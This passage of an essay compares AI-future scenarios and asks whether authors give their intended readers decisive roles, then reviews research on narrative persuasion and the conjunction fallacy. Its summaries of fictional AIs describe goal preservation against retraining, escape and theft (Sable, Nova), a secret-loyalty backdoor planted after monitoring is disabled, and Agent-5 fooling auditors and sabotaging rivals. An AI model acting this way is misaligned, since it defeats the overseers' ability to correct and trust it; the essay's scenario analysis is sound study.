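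The team then removed combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It assumed, for example, that America and China would not start an arms race over AI that could not speed up AI research. The other seven questions can be answered in 2⁷ ways, so this assumption alone removes 128 of the 512 combinations. The team sorted the rest into about ten stories and revised them with advice from some 20 experts. It gave no probabilities, because it wanted readers to consider how decisions could lead to each future.

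The intended reader clearly affected this selection. The team left out futures in which anyone can download powerful AI models and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It thought misuse mattered more for policy, though it did not consider these futures unlikely.

But two of the nine questions selected are about the United States and China, while the European Union appears only as a party to a possible treaty. The public does not appear at all. The team considered including a backlash in which more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens wanted to stop AI progress completely, but left it out because it would matter mainly by making other things more likely, such as a treaty.

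The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* tells the five stories in full.

| Scenario | What separates the two endings | What Europe can do | What Europe cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Whether one company's huge training run succeeds | Build products on free models; turn its cybersecurity agency into a police force | Recall a dangerous model after people have downloaded it |
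| Big AI | How far a US order against open models reaches abroad | Fund its own models; enforce its own laws | Quickly replace American services if the companies leave |
| Diplomacy | Whether researchers learn to align advanced AI | Pay for safety research; help to write a treaty | Study the models that America and China keep secret |
| Arms race | Whether China invades Taiwan or blockades it | Mediate; help to monitor a truce | Stop the race, or escape American export rules |
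| Take-off | Whether the AIs really share human goals | Adopt AI cautiously; lead on protection against engineered diseases | Slow down the two leading companies |

The ending depends on how the technology turns out in Plateau, Diplomacy and Take-off, and on a choice made in Washington or Beijing in Big AI and Arms race. European officials see their own institutions act in every scenario, but those institutions never decide which ending follows.

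Europe's earlier choices still affect how badly it suffers. In one ending of Big AI, the US president bars cloud companies from hosting large training runs for open models, even abroad. The European Commission responds with surprise audits and steeper penalties, and American companies hint that they will leave. The Commission refuses to give in, the companies start to suspend their services, and Europe struggles to keep essential systems running. In the other ending, a European company called NimbusAI has already built a competitive model on a new European computing cluster. One American company leaves and four stay. An official could reasonably conclude that Europe needs an alternative to American companies before it confronts them.

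Europe gains most in the ending of Arms race in which America and China step back from nuclear war. The EU helps to monitor their truce, and the monitors get more authority with each crisis. The EU then argues that it cannot inspect systems it does not understand, and wins permission to build its own advanced AI. This would please readers in Brussels, but CFG says it included the ending because experts suggested a lasting stand-off. The team had first assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict.

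Those experts included Kokotajlo and Lifland of *AI 2027*, so where the two projects have similar casts, such as a dominant American company and a worried president, they are not independent evidence about who will hold power.

Ordinary people have a little more influence here than in *AI 2027*. In Diplomacy, an AI called Nova escapes and steals about $140,000, and the resulting public alarm helps bring about an international summit. Millions of "AI-refusers" later avoid the technology and begin to affect European policy debates. In Arms race, protesters in several countries demand to know what their governments are hiding, but this has little effect.

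Officials are meant to test their policies against all five scenarios and find the ones that hold up. In *AI Preparedness*, Janků, Bogerd and colleagues did this for twenty policy options, grouped under building capacity, defending digital sovereignty and leading global governance. They also rated how urgent and politically feasible each option was. This exercise gives European officials a larger role than the stories do.

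"Europe 2031", a newer scenario published by a group of AI experts in June 2026, comes much closer to treating European leaders as deciders. It warns that Europe could be irrelevant within a few years unless it adopts its most ambitious policy agenda since the war. AIDAQ's *After Europe 2031* (2026) describes intense debate about the scenario in European capitals.

### Sable, an AI that nobody stops

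Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has studied the dangers of advanced AI for two decades. The book is for general readers, but the institute hopes to reach politicians through them. In its 2024 communications strategy, the institute named policymakers and their staff as its main audience. It said it also needed the general public, because elected politicians want to please their voters.

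The middle of the book follows Sable, an AI built by a fictional company called Galvanic. Sable remembers what it has learned and reasons in strings of numbers rather than English, so the staff cannot read its thoughts directly. Galvanic lets it work on famous mathematical problems overnight, using 200,000 processors. During the run, Sable realises that further training could change what it wants, and it finds a way to think that will preserve its goals.

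Galvanic then puts Sable to work for customers. A copy escapes, runs secretly on other computers, acquires money and gets people to do things for it. It cannot kill everyone yet, because it needs people to keep the power stations and chip factories running. But people might also build a rival AI, so it arranges the release of a virus that gives people cancer. The survivors turn to AI for treatments and to robots for labour, which gives Sable the computing power and factories it lacked. Once it has made itself much more intelligent and no longer depends on people, it uses up the Earth's resources and humanity dies out.

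In this story, Galvanic's managers decide to train and sell Sable, strangers accept its money, and governments devote more computers to finding a cure. None of these choices changes the ending, and there is no branch point. Yudkowsky and Soares present the plot as one of many possible routes and claim confidence only about the ending. In their view, the choice that matters is whether to build such a system at all, and it comes before the story begins.

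The Sable scenario in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* fits poorly with the idea that writers give their readers an important part. Members of the public appear as patients, hired hands and victims, and officials have no important part either. But the lack of a decision-maker suits the book's argument. If a wise committee could vote to shut Sable down, as the one in *AI 2027* does with Agent-4, readers might conclude that the world needs wiser committees rather than a ban.

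A single invented story cannot show that such an escape is likely, and a sceptic can object that Sable's plans work too often. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a superintelligence whose plan failed would try another. This is a reasonable defence of the ending, but it assumes Sable is far more capable than the people who might catch it. Readers who doubt that will not find the story persuasive.

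In the last chapters, human choices matter again. Yudkowsky and Soares want the major powers to sign a treaty that stops anyone from developing superintelligence. Governments would gather powerful chips in places that inspectors can monitor. The limit for anyone outside this system could be as low as eight of the best chips of 2024. Governments would also ban research into more efficient ways of building AI, and be ready to destroy a data centre whose owner defied the treaty. Yudkowsky and Soares want politicians to tell their colleagues and other countries that they are open to such a deal, and journalists to treat the danger as a serious subject. They say everyone else can write to their representatives, vote, protest lawfully and talk about the danger.

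So the book appeals to the public to influence a decision by national leaders, because citizens can make it safe, or necessary, for a politician to support a treaty. The story of Sable does not show this, since no voter in it influences anyone.

### A memo to investors from June 2028

On 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence*, a memo dated 30 June 2028. It quickly became known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". James van Geelen, the firm's founder, wrote it with Alap Shah, chief investment officer at Lotus Technology Management. Shah contributed the idea and wrote two companion pieces.

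The memo, which its preface calls "a scenario, not a prediction", is clearly written for investors. It prints stock-market codes beside company names and ends by telling readers that, "as investors", they still have time to check which of their holdings depend on assumptions that will not survive the decade. It adds that society also has time to be proactive, but doesn't explain how.

The trouble starts with software companies, because by late 2025 a competent developer with AI tools can copy the main functions of a business program in weeks. Customers can threaten to build their own, and one uses the threat to get a 30% discount. ServiceNow, which sells software to large companies, also loses revenue because it charges for each user, so a customer that cuts 15% of its staff cancels 15% of its licences. ServiceNow then dismisses 15% of its own staff and spends the savings on AI.

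In most recessions, companies cut their spending on new technology. Citrini explains why they don't in its scenario with the example of a company that used to spend $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI. It now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its combined spending has fallen from $105 million to $90 million, but it pays AI suppliers four times as much.

AI agents also start shopping for consumers. They compare every delivery app, insurer and travel site, so companies that relied on customers' habit or laziness lose their advantage. The agents avoid card fees of 2–3% by paying with stablecoins, digital tokens tied to an ordinary currency. DoorDash, Mastercard and American Express all suffer.

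The layoffs hit well-paid office workers hardest. By Citrini Research's figures, the top tenth of American earners account for more than half of consumer spending, so a 2% fall in white-collar employment reduces non-essential spending by 3–4%. A product manager who earned $180,000 now makes $45,000 driving for Uber. Others like her compete for the same work, which lowers pay for people already doing it.

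The damage then spreads to lenders. Private investment funds had bought software companies with borrowed money, assuming customers would keep renewing their subscriptions. In September 2027 Zendesk, which makes customer-service software, breaks the terms of a $5 billion loan. The lenders say they can wait for a recovery because their investors cannot withdraw. But much of the money belongs to life insurers that the lenders own, and regulators now want those insurers to hold more capital. Markets crash in November.

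By June 2028, US unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its peak in October 2026. Mortgages worth $13 trillion are in doubt because even borrowers with excellent credit records have lost the salaries they expected to pay with.

### Everyone reacts and nobody decides

The memo has a large cast of companies, lenders, credit-rating agencies, insurance regulators and AI shopping agents. Each company acts in its own interest, and their combined actions wreck the economy. The chair of the Federal Reserve's main role is to describe the crash. The administration considers payments to displaced workers and a tax on AI computing, but the parties quarrel over both. Demonstrators blockade the San Francisco offices of Anthropic and OpenAI for three weeks, and so achieve more than the protesters in *AI 2027*. The memo ends before the mortgage market either collapses or recovers,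 so it has no branch point and no character who decides the outcome.

Firms and markets control the outcome, which fits a scenario written for investors, but the investors in the story have no control over it. They first treat the danger as a problem only for software companies, then only for a few lenders, and are wrong both times. The memo's narrator has the most flattering role, as an analyst who claims to have given the right warning in January 2027. Readers can share that role by selling early, which protects their own portfolios, but if enough of them sell, they cause the fall in prices they fear.

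Chief executives have more power in the story, since they order the layoffs. The memo reached them too, through a Fortune newsletter where Brady (2026) discussed it two days after publication. But the memo gives them little reason to hold back, because in the story any company that keeps its staff while its rivals cut theirs will lose.

### The sell-off on 23 February

The social media post that launched the memo drew 19 million views in a day, according to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026). On the Monday after publication, the S&P 500 fell by more than 1% and software shares by more than 4%, as Fahrutdinov reports in *"Alchemist" who earned 200%*. Shares in four companies that the memo had named also fell. DoorDash lost more than 6%, according to Digital Today, and during the session American Express was down 7.6%, Blackstone 7.1% and KKR 8.2%, according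 to *Stock Market Update*.

Other news may also have contributed to the falls. Anthropic announced that day that its coding tool could modernise programs in COBOL, an old language used mainly on IBM computers, and the writer Nassim Taleb warned that the AI rally was vulnerable. Shares in KKR and Blackstone had started falling the week before, after a report that another lender, Blue Owl, was limiting withdrawals. DoorDash's fall is better evidence of the memo's influence, because neither COBOL nor Blue Owl has much to do with food delivery. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first market dip caused partly by a self-published work of fiction.

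Van Geelen said the reaction surprised him, and that he would not have made the memo free if he had expected it. He thought investors were already nervous and that the memo had given them a worst case to focus on. His newsletter had more than 119,000 subscribers, but he was not used to an audience that included most of Wall Street.

The two authors had different financial interests. Fahrutdinov reports that Van Geelen's firm had not bet against ServiceNow, DoorDash or American Express, and that it owned shares in AI companies such as Nvidia. That portfolio is partly consistent with the memo, in which Nvidia still has record revenues. Shah told Bloomberg TV that his firm held bets against businesses it expected AI to disrupt (Taipei Times, 2026). His firm therefore stood to gain if readers believed the scenario and sold their shares in those businesses, though he may have placed the bets because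 he believed the scenario himself.

### What economists disputed

The most detailed reply came from Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities, and Lichtenberg (2026) summarises it in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. Flight pointed out that job adverts for software engineers had risen 11% in a year and that daily use of AI at work was stable. These figures cannot rule out a collapse in 2027, but they fit poorly with a story in which the layoffs begin in early 2026.

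Flight also argued that replacing office workers would take vastly more computing power than companies now use. The extra demand would raise the price of computing, and companies would keep their staff wherever people were cheaper. This would be a natural brake, which Citrini says does not exist. But the brake is weak on Citrini's numbers. Its AI agent does the work of a $180,000 manager for $200 a month, or $2,400 a year, so the price would have to rise 75-fold before the manager cost less.

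His objection about demand is stronger. The economist Brad DeLong, whom Barro quotes, calls the step from high productivity to a crash "a conjuring trick, not an argument". When AI makes production cheaper, the money saved is still available to spend. In Citrini's example, the company that cuts its costs by $15 million can lower its prices, invest the money or pay it to shareholders. The shareholders will spend or reinvest some of it, and the government will tax some of it. Total demand would collapse only if wages fell sharply and the owners of capital spent almost nothing.

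The memo's defenders pointed to the "Engels' pause", a period of early British industrialisation when output per person grew but wages stagnated. Robert Allen, the economist who named it, thinks something similar has been happening in Britain and America since the early 1970s. The comparison supports the memo's claim that workers may not share in the gains from AI. It gives less support to the prediction of a crash, since the British economy kept growing throughout the pause.

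Other critics disputed the passive role the memo gives Washington. Axios questioned whether the government would let unemployment rise so far without an aggressive response. Smith (2026), in *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, thinks AI probably won't crash the economy, and that policymakers would know what to do if it did. On this view, the scenario should show the Federal Reserve and Congress making decisions. Citrini answers that interest rate cuts can calm lenders but cannot make human work valuable again, which leaves taxes and direct payments that Congress would have to approve. Investors cannot levy taxes, and Shah has since asked governments to tax windfall gains from AI to cushion the job losses.

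## Does the intended reader explain the cast?

Neither investors nor European officials decide the outcome in the scenarios written for them. Two more texts, both by people connected with *AI 2027*, help test whether authors put their intended readers in charge. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), written for an online forum, describes the next five years of AI. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) is about a chief executive who makes his company's AIs secretly loyal to himself.

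| Scenario | Intended reader | Known readers | Deciders | Absent, or with little say | What the reader should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What 2026 looks like* | People who study AI risk | Forum users | Nobody | Courts, unions | Write rival scenarios |
| Situational Awareness | AI researchers, investors, officials | Silicon Valley, policy circles | Head of the government project | Voters, unions | Tighten security, support the project |
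| *AI 2027* | Informed general readers, specialists | Millions, including Vice President Vance | Committee, president, company leaders, Chinese leadership | Congress, courts, the public | Debate the forecast, write alternatives |
| Kastner's story | Blog readers, governments | Blog and forum users | Chief executive | Congress, voters | Make AI companies more open |
| *AI 2040* | US policymakers | AI researchers, journalists, bloggers | US president, Chinese leadership | Congress, other governments | Negotiate a slowdown |
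| RAND's crisis games | US officials | Analysts, some officials | Nobody in the room | Congress, courts, unions | Prepare for a crisis |
| CFG's five futures | European policymakers | Little evidence | Washington or Beijing in two, nobody in three | European institutions, the public | Test policies |
| The Sable story | General public, and politicians through them | Book buyers | Nobody | Officials, voters | Support a treaty |
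| Citrini's memo | Investors | Wall Street and far beyond | Nobody | Investors, Congress | Check their holdings |

Some entries for intended readers are uncertain. One person asked on the AI Futures Project's blog, "Who is the intended audience of these posts?" Aschenbrenner wrote largely for researchers and investors, but The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) reports that people in policy circles also read him widely.

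If authors gave their intended readers the power to decide, the second and fourth columns would match. The only clear match is *AI 2040*. AI Futures Project describes it as illustrating "our recommendation to US policymakers", and a US president makes the choice in it. *Situational Awareness* is a partial match, since a researcher could imagine running The Project. In the other seven, the intended readers either have no part in the decision or share it with much more powerful people. These are well-known scenarios rather than a random sample, so the count is only a rough guide.

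The rest of the cast matches the intended readers much more closely. Scenarios for European officials show the Commission at work, and those for investors feature companies whose shares they may own. The intended reader seems to affect whose world the story describes more than who controls that world.

### A 2021 story without a decider

The most useful comparison is between four texts from one group, though not all have the same lead author. Kokotajlo wrote the first alone and led the team behind *AI 2027*. Thomas Larsen is the lead author of *AI 2040*, which lists Kokotajlo last of six authors. Alex Kastner developed his story with AI Futures Project while on MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

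Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 looks like* on the forum LessWrong in August 2021. He had written it for a workshop, and his colleagues at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, wanted a collection of such stories to use in discussing strategy. He described 2022, then described 2023 as if those events had happened, and so on. He complained that most authors start with an ending and arrange the story to reach it.

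In his story, the largest models of 2023 cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and excitement about them fades in 2024 when many of the promised applications don't work. In 2025 AIs learn to match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. The same methods produce useful assistants in 2026.

In one scenario, political campaigns and governments train AIs to persuade. They poll people who have seen a piece of content and reward the AI if opinion has moved the way they wanted. By 2026 the internet has split into four territories, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Western governments can hardly act, because their politicians have grown up on the same propaganda as everyone else.

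By then hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots. When a chatbot offends some group, its members share screenshots, the company adjusts the training, and the cycle repeats. Chatbots that deny having feelings bore users, so training produces chatbots that describe their pains and pleasures and call for justice. Some chief executives try to stop their AIs from encouraging higher taxes or heavier regulation. Many of their employees resist, and the executives succeed only some of the time.

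The story has no branch point, and nobody in it could change the ending with one decision. Its intended readers, the AI risk community, do appear in it. In 2023 they start a big project to automate the study of what happens inside AI systems, and in 2025 they begin asking AIs whether they are aligned. An AI writes most of a popular LessWrong post. None of this makes much difference, so these readers are in much the same position as the European officials in CFG's scenarios.

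### A chief executive takes power in secret

Kastner's story takes place in the world of *AI 2027*, with the same company, OpenBrain, and the same pace of progress, though the technical assumptions are different. OpenBrain can give its AIs the goals it intends, but nobody can reliably check afterwards which goals an AI has. AI Futures Project admits that these two assumptions are in tension. The story also depends on one company being well ahead and its chief executive being hungry for power.

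In July 2027 the chief executive worries that the government will soon nationalise OpenBrain or regulate it out of existence. He has access to a version of Agent-3 that never refuses a request and keeps no record of conversations. It predicts that a team of its copies could make all the company's AIs loyal to him if someone switched off some of the monitoring. In August he gets the remaining permissions from a few submissive employees by claiming they are for a secret investigation into spies. The copies then retrain the AIs on corrupted data. The next model, Agent-4, appears to follow OpenBrain's written rules but serves him.

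The president then creates an Oversight Committee, as in *AI 2027*, and the chief executive becomes just one of its voting members. Some other members consider taking more power for themselves, but Agent-4 talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. It also makes sure that its successor, Agent-5, has the same secret loyalty.

In early 2028 the president merges the rival American projects into OpenBrain's. The rivals' chief executives distrust OpenBrain and insist on having their own AIs audit Agent-5. Agent-5 recognises the tests and fools the auditors, and officials attribute the executives' continuing complaints to envy.

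Agent-5 writes the chief executive's speeches, promotes favourable stories about him on social media and sabotages his rivals at important moments. One of his allies wins the presidential election and makes him a special adviser. Agent-5 has planted hidden weaknesses in the Pentagon's autonomous weapons, so the chief executive could stage a coup, but he doesn't need one. He replaces the president's advisers one by one until foreign diplomats negotiate with him first and hold a ceremonial meeting with the president afterwards. He controls America's share of the future, while people enjoy peace, new medicines and plenty of goods.

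Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator at 2% to 20%, assuming AI doesn't take over. They think a government that was worried enough could prevent this, and that doing so would be easier than preventing misalignment. They recommend early transparency rules for AI companies and, later, tamper-proof monitoring of everyone who works at them.

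### What changes between the four texts

The first and last texts fit the idea that the intended reader determines the cast. Kokotajlo wrote the first for a forum in 2021, and no official in it makes a decisive choice. The last, *AI 2040*, addresses US policymakers, and its plot depends on a president.

The intended reader is less helpful in explaining the two in between. *AI 2027* and Kastner's story share a company, a president and an Oversight Committee, and many of the same people probably read both. Yet the committee determines the future in *AI 2027*, while in Kastner's story it has lost before its first meeting. The difference comes from the technical assumptions. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 is misaligned and the staff have found clues, so the committee can still vote to shut it down. In Kastner's story, the AI is secretly loyal to one man and passes every test, so only his choice mattered.

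The 2021 text is a poor control for the others because it stops before the critical years. The committee in *AI 2027* does not exist until October 2027, so a story that ends in 2026 could lack one simply because there is nothing yet to oversee. In a later note, Kokotajlo said that AI takes over in his unfinished draft for 2027. When a reader doubted that governments would pay for the vast engineering projects he expected to follow, he replied that governments probably wouldn't have much of a say. The unpublished draft may therefore have had no people making the key decisions either, or it may have included a meeting where they did.

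Kokotajlo's views also changed. In the same note he said he had become a bit less concerned about AI propaganda, which paralyses governments in the 2021 story. He also went to work at OpenAI, where his work included scenario planning. The texts had different purposes too. Kokotajlo wrote the 2021 story partly to learn by writing it, *AI 2027* is a forecast, *AI 2040* is a recommendation, and Kastner's story explores one danger in detail. Scott Alexander helped write all three later texts, but their other contributors varied.

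### How well each explanation holds up

The *AI 2040* team's edits for readers in Washington show that the intended reader affects framing. In a 2025 question session on Astral Codex Ten, someone whose friends had despaired after reading *AI 2027* asked what it would take for the team to call publicly for a pause. The team replied that it planned a "playbook" of recommendations for governments and AI companies. It had therefore chosen those readers before it published a story in which a president follows such advice, which is some evidence that the intended reader also affects the cast.

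Another comment in that discussion said that a peaceful mass movement or a general strike by AI laboratory employees might prevent catastrophe. Either could have been the turning point of *AI 2040*. The team may have chosen neither because its readers were officials, or because it thought they were less likely to work.

Simple flattery is a much weaker explanation of the cast. Millions of people have read *AI 2027*, and hardly any of them could sit on an Oversight Committee. The powerful characters also often fail. Kastner makes a company chief the villain, and the officials in that story approve the merger that strengthens him and dismiss the people who suspect him. These failures count against flattery, although officials could still enjoy a story in which the danger is a businessman and the remedy is government oversight. The failures could also be a warning to officials, as they could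 be in *AI 2027*.

Of the four explanations, a sincere belief that power will be concentrated has the best support. In 2025, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, that "basically 10 minds" could decide almost everything. He was imagining one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* similarly says that if AI is aligned, power will by default go to a double-digit number of technology oligarchs and members of the executive branch. The team has expressed this belief to podcast listeners and blog readers as well as to policymakers, so it doesn't seem to have been invented to persuade officials.

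The belief explains why there are so few decision-makers better than it explains who they are. Kokotajlo's ten minds are AIs, and he said that nobody currently decides their values because nobody knows how to. A reader could accept all of this and still expect a court or Congress to take control of the companies first. Holding the belief sincerely is also no evidence that it is true.

A comparison of texts from outside this circle also suggests that writers' beliefs shape the cast more than their intended readers do. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) analyses one manifesto-like text from each of three camps, asking, among other things, who wins, who loses and who can still act. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects whoever controls superintelligence to gain power briefly before everyone loses, and wants governments to act together. The venture capitalist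 Marc Andreessen gives the leading role to entrepreneurs and treats regulators as obstacles. The Distributed AI Research Institute wants marginalised communities to help shape technology and to be able to refuse it. All three texts are open to the general public, yet each has a different hero. But each camp also has its own followers, so the intended readers may still differ, and one text per camp is a small sample.

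Storytelling explains less of the cast than it first seems to. Neither Citrini's memo nor the 2021 text has a decider, yet the memo attracted an enormous audience and the 2021 text is vivid, so a writer does not need a president or a committee to hold readers' attention. According to the *AI 2027* project's introduction, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Alexander volunteered to rewrite material that the team already had. Storytelling probably does explain why *AI 2027* presents the choice as a single vote followed by two endings.

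The authors wrote about institutions after gaining experience of them. Kokotajlo wrote about forum users and online propaganda in 2021, and about executives, safety staff and defence contracts after working at OpenAI. Larsen had worked in policy advocacy before he led work on a plan for a president. But AI companies also became much more powerful between 2021 and 2025, so an author with no experience of them might also have written more about them. In the comments on Kastner's story at AI Futures Project, one reader suggested a similar cast, asking for versions with a president in place of the chief executive, a power struggle inside a small group, or several rival companies. None of these gives the decision to a union, a court or a foreign parliament.

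### Why all four can be true at once

An author who believes that a few people will decide the future of AI may choose both an elite cast and an elite audience for that reason, so the two can match even if the audience has no effect on the cast. If, say, nine in ten authors with this belief would write an elite cast, and so would nine in ten authors who only wanted to impress officials, then an elite cast doesn't help tell the two kinds of author apart.

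The causes can also strengthen one another. An author who wants to reach officials will meet them, run exercises with them and learn how their offices work. The author's next scenario will describe those offices in more detail, making the officials' choices easier to imagine and perhaps their power look greater. After a few years, even the author might not know which cause came first.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

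Kokotajlo's unfinished 2027 draft would be especially useful evidence. He wrote it for a forum before he worked at OpenAI, and it covers the year in which the committee votes in *AI 2027*. If a president or a small committee already made the crucial choice in that draft, neither his later readers nor his time at OpenAI could explain that choice. A draft with no such choice would be harder to interpret, because his views on the technology also changed after he wrote it.

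Early drafts of *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* could also help, particularly if they include editors' notes. Drafts of *AI 2027* from before and after Alexander rewrote it would show whether he reduced the number of deciders or only made the existing ones more interesting. For *AI 2040*, the most useful evidence would be a note advising the team to replace Congress or a protest movement with a president because officials would find that more appealing. If a note showed that the team made this change because it thought Congress would act too slowly, that would support the concentration explanation instead.

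An even better test would be for one team to write the same forecast for two audiences. The versions CFG hopes to write for different specialists would allow this if the underlying forecasts stayed the same.

A proper experiment would give several writers the same list of technical events and the same assumptions about who controls the AIs. Half of the writers, chosen at random, would write for Senate staff and the other half for union organisers. People who did not know the intended audience would then identify the deciders in each version. If strikes changed the ending only in the versions for unions, the intended reader would be a cause of the cast. If every version depended on a president, the researchers could repeat the task with judges and trade unionists as the writers, to see whether people with different experience see different deciders in the same events. They could also ask for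 a plain chronology with no scenes or characters. Any deciders who appeared in the stories but not in the chronologies would probably be there to serve the plot.

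## How a story about deciders affects its readers' judgement

A small cast may change how readers react, whatever the authors' reasons for choosing it. Psychologists have studied why stories persuade people and how imagining an event changes their estimates of its probability. Most of their participants were students, and almost none of the research is about AI.

### Absorption, identification and fear

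Melanie Green and Timothy Brock, in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000), gave people a story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. They measured "transportation", meaning how far the story had absorbed each reader's attention, feelings and imagination. The most absorbed readers were more likely to accept beliefs that the story implied, such as that psychiatric patients should have less freedom. They also liked the main characters more and noticed fewer false notes in the text. Labelling the story as fact or fiction generally made no difference.

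This is a reason to doubt that disclaimers have much effect on absorbed readers. *AI 2027*, for example, denies that it recommends anything, and the preface to Citrini's memo calls it a scenario rather than a prediction. The comparison is loose, since Green and Brock's labels concerned whether the events had happened, not how likely they were.

There is some evidence that a character who resembles the reader has a stronger effect. Shortly before the 2008 US presidential election, Geoff Kaufman and Lisa Libby gave 82 students a story about a student who overcomes several obstacles to vote. *Changing Beliefs and Behavior Through Experience-Taking* (2012) reports that 65% of those who read a first-person version about a student at their own university later said they had voted, compared with 29% when the narrator attended a different university. Each of the four versions of the story had only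 about 20 readers, so the true difference could be much smaller. In experiments by Cohen, Weimann-Saks and Mazor-Tregerman (2018), audiences did not identify more with characters who were demographically similar to them.

An official may identify with an official in a scenario, but a shared job title probably isn't enough to make that happen. *AI 2027* doesn't name its committee members or tell the story from their point of view. A tabletop exercise is much closer to Kaufman and Libby's first-person story than *AI 2027* is, because the player has to speak and choose as the character.

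Fear may also help a scenario to persuade. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples with more than 27,000 participants in total. Frightening messages had a modest effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and the effect was about twice as large when the message also told people they could do something effective. They also worked better when they recommended a one-time action.

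A vote to slow down is a single action, and it works in one ending of *AI 2027*. For a reader who could sit on an Oversight Committee, the story therefore combines a threat with a remedy. Other readers face the same threat but can't carry out the remedy themselves, which may be why some of them despaired. But many of the messages in this research were about health, and a smoker can quit without anyone else's agreement, while even a committee member has only one vote in ten.

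Nobody appears to have tested whether the choice of decider in an AI scenario affects readers' judgement. A researcher could give officials versions of the same story in which a president, Congress or nobody makes the decision, then ask them what they expect to happen and what they intend to do. Vice President Vance read *AI 2027*, but without such a comparison nobody can tell from this whether its cast influenced his judgement.

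### Imagining an event makes it seem likelier

Before the 1976 election, Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who had imagined Carter winning then gave him a better chance than those who had imagined Ford winning did, although neither group had learned anything new about the candidates. Carroll's explanation is that people judge an event more likely when it comes to mind easily.

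He got a weaker result with college football. Another 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the previous year's champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to expect the team to be invited to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's record did not differ. In both experiments, students who also had to explain the imagined event gave much the same answers as those who had only imagined it.

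Reynolds and co-authors list several other studies with similar results. In one, people who imagined being arrested for a crime or winning a contest came to think that event was more likely to happen to them. But imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. In their own experiment, people imagined catching an invented disease. Catching it seemed more likely to them if its symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches and muscle aches, and less likely if they were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver.

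Readers can picture a committee of ten people around a table much more easily than AI slowing down through a series of court rulings, insurance contracts and state laws. Those who struggle to picture such a slowdown may take that as a sign that it won't happen. Authors who choose a small cast only to make the story easier to follow could therefore also be changing their readers' forecasts.

### Why a decision with a motive seems more probable

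Two events can never be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen alone. People often break this rule when one event could explain the other. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman tested this on 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work.

One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14% on average. The other group put the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations at 0.47%. The second estimate should have been lower, because relations could also break down without an invasion, but it was more than three times as high. Estimates were also higher for a 30% fall in American oil consumption together with a dramatic rise in prices (0.36%)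 than for the fall alone (0.22%).

Motives can have the same effect as causes. Tversky and Kahneman gave students a description of an importer under police investigation and a list of things he might have done. Some lists said that he had killed an employee, while others said that he had killed the employee "to prevent him from talking to the police". The students ranked the killing as more probable when it came with this motive, even though he could have killed the employee for many other reasons.

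Scenarios about deciders often explain why their characters act as they do. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the president refuses a pause because OpenBrain's leaders have convinced him that America is winning. That motive makes the refusal easier to believe, but it also describes a narrower set of futures, since a president might refuse for many other reasons. Citrini's memo gives its companies equally clear motives, so a scenario can have this effect without any politicians. These experiments support Krier's suspicion that detail gives scenarios a false coherence.

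Supporters of AI safety have long known about this problem. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, a LessWrong post, Yudkowsky asks readers how many details their favourite futurists add to their predictions. He and Soares claim confidence only in the ending of their Sable story.

How often people make the error depends on how the question is worded. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure cannot be higher than the first, but 65% of the students gave a higher one. The error rate fell to 25% when the question asked how many of 100 men fit each description, and to 11% when students also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. Tversky and Kahneman had designed their problems to produce errors, so these rates don't show how common such errors are in everyday life.

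Some psychologists doubt that all of these answers are errors, because words like "probable" and "and" have several everyday meanings. Hertwig and Kahneman disagreed about this and ran experiments together, with Mellers as a neutral arbiter. In 2001 they reported finding the error in some versions of the problem but not in others. Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the experiments in 2021 and found that neither clearer wording nor asking for a number of people removed the error where it occurred. The Istanbul result is harder to explain by wording, because each forecaster saw only one version and could not have interpreted it by contrast with the other.

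### One long chain and several short routes

Tversky and Kahneman also warn that scenarios lead people to overrate the chance of an outcome that needs a series of likely steps, compared with one that can happen in many ways, each unlikely.

Suppose a slowdown requires six choices in a row. The president takes the evidence seriously, China agrees to talk, both sides accept inspections, Congress pays for them, the companies comply and the researchers use the time well. If each choice has an 80% chance of going right once the earlier ones have, the chance of all six is

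0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

The six-step story is nearly three times as likely to fail at some step as to come true in full, and a seventh step would lower its chance of coming true to 21%. A reader who goes through it one step at a time may still accept the whole story, because every step will seem plausible.

Now suppose that this kind of agreement between leaders has a 10% chance, and that three other things could each slow AI down with a chance of 5%: a court order, a refusal to work by laboratory employees, and a withdrawal of insurance. If the four are independent, the chance of at least one is

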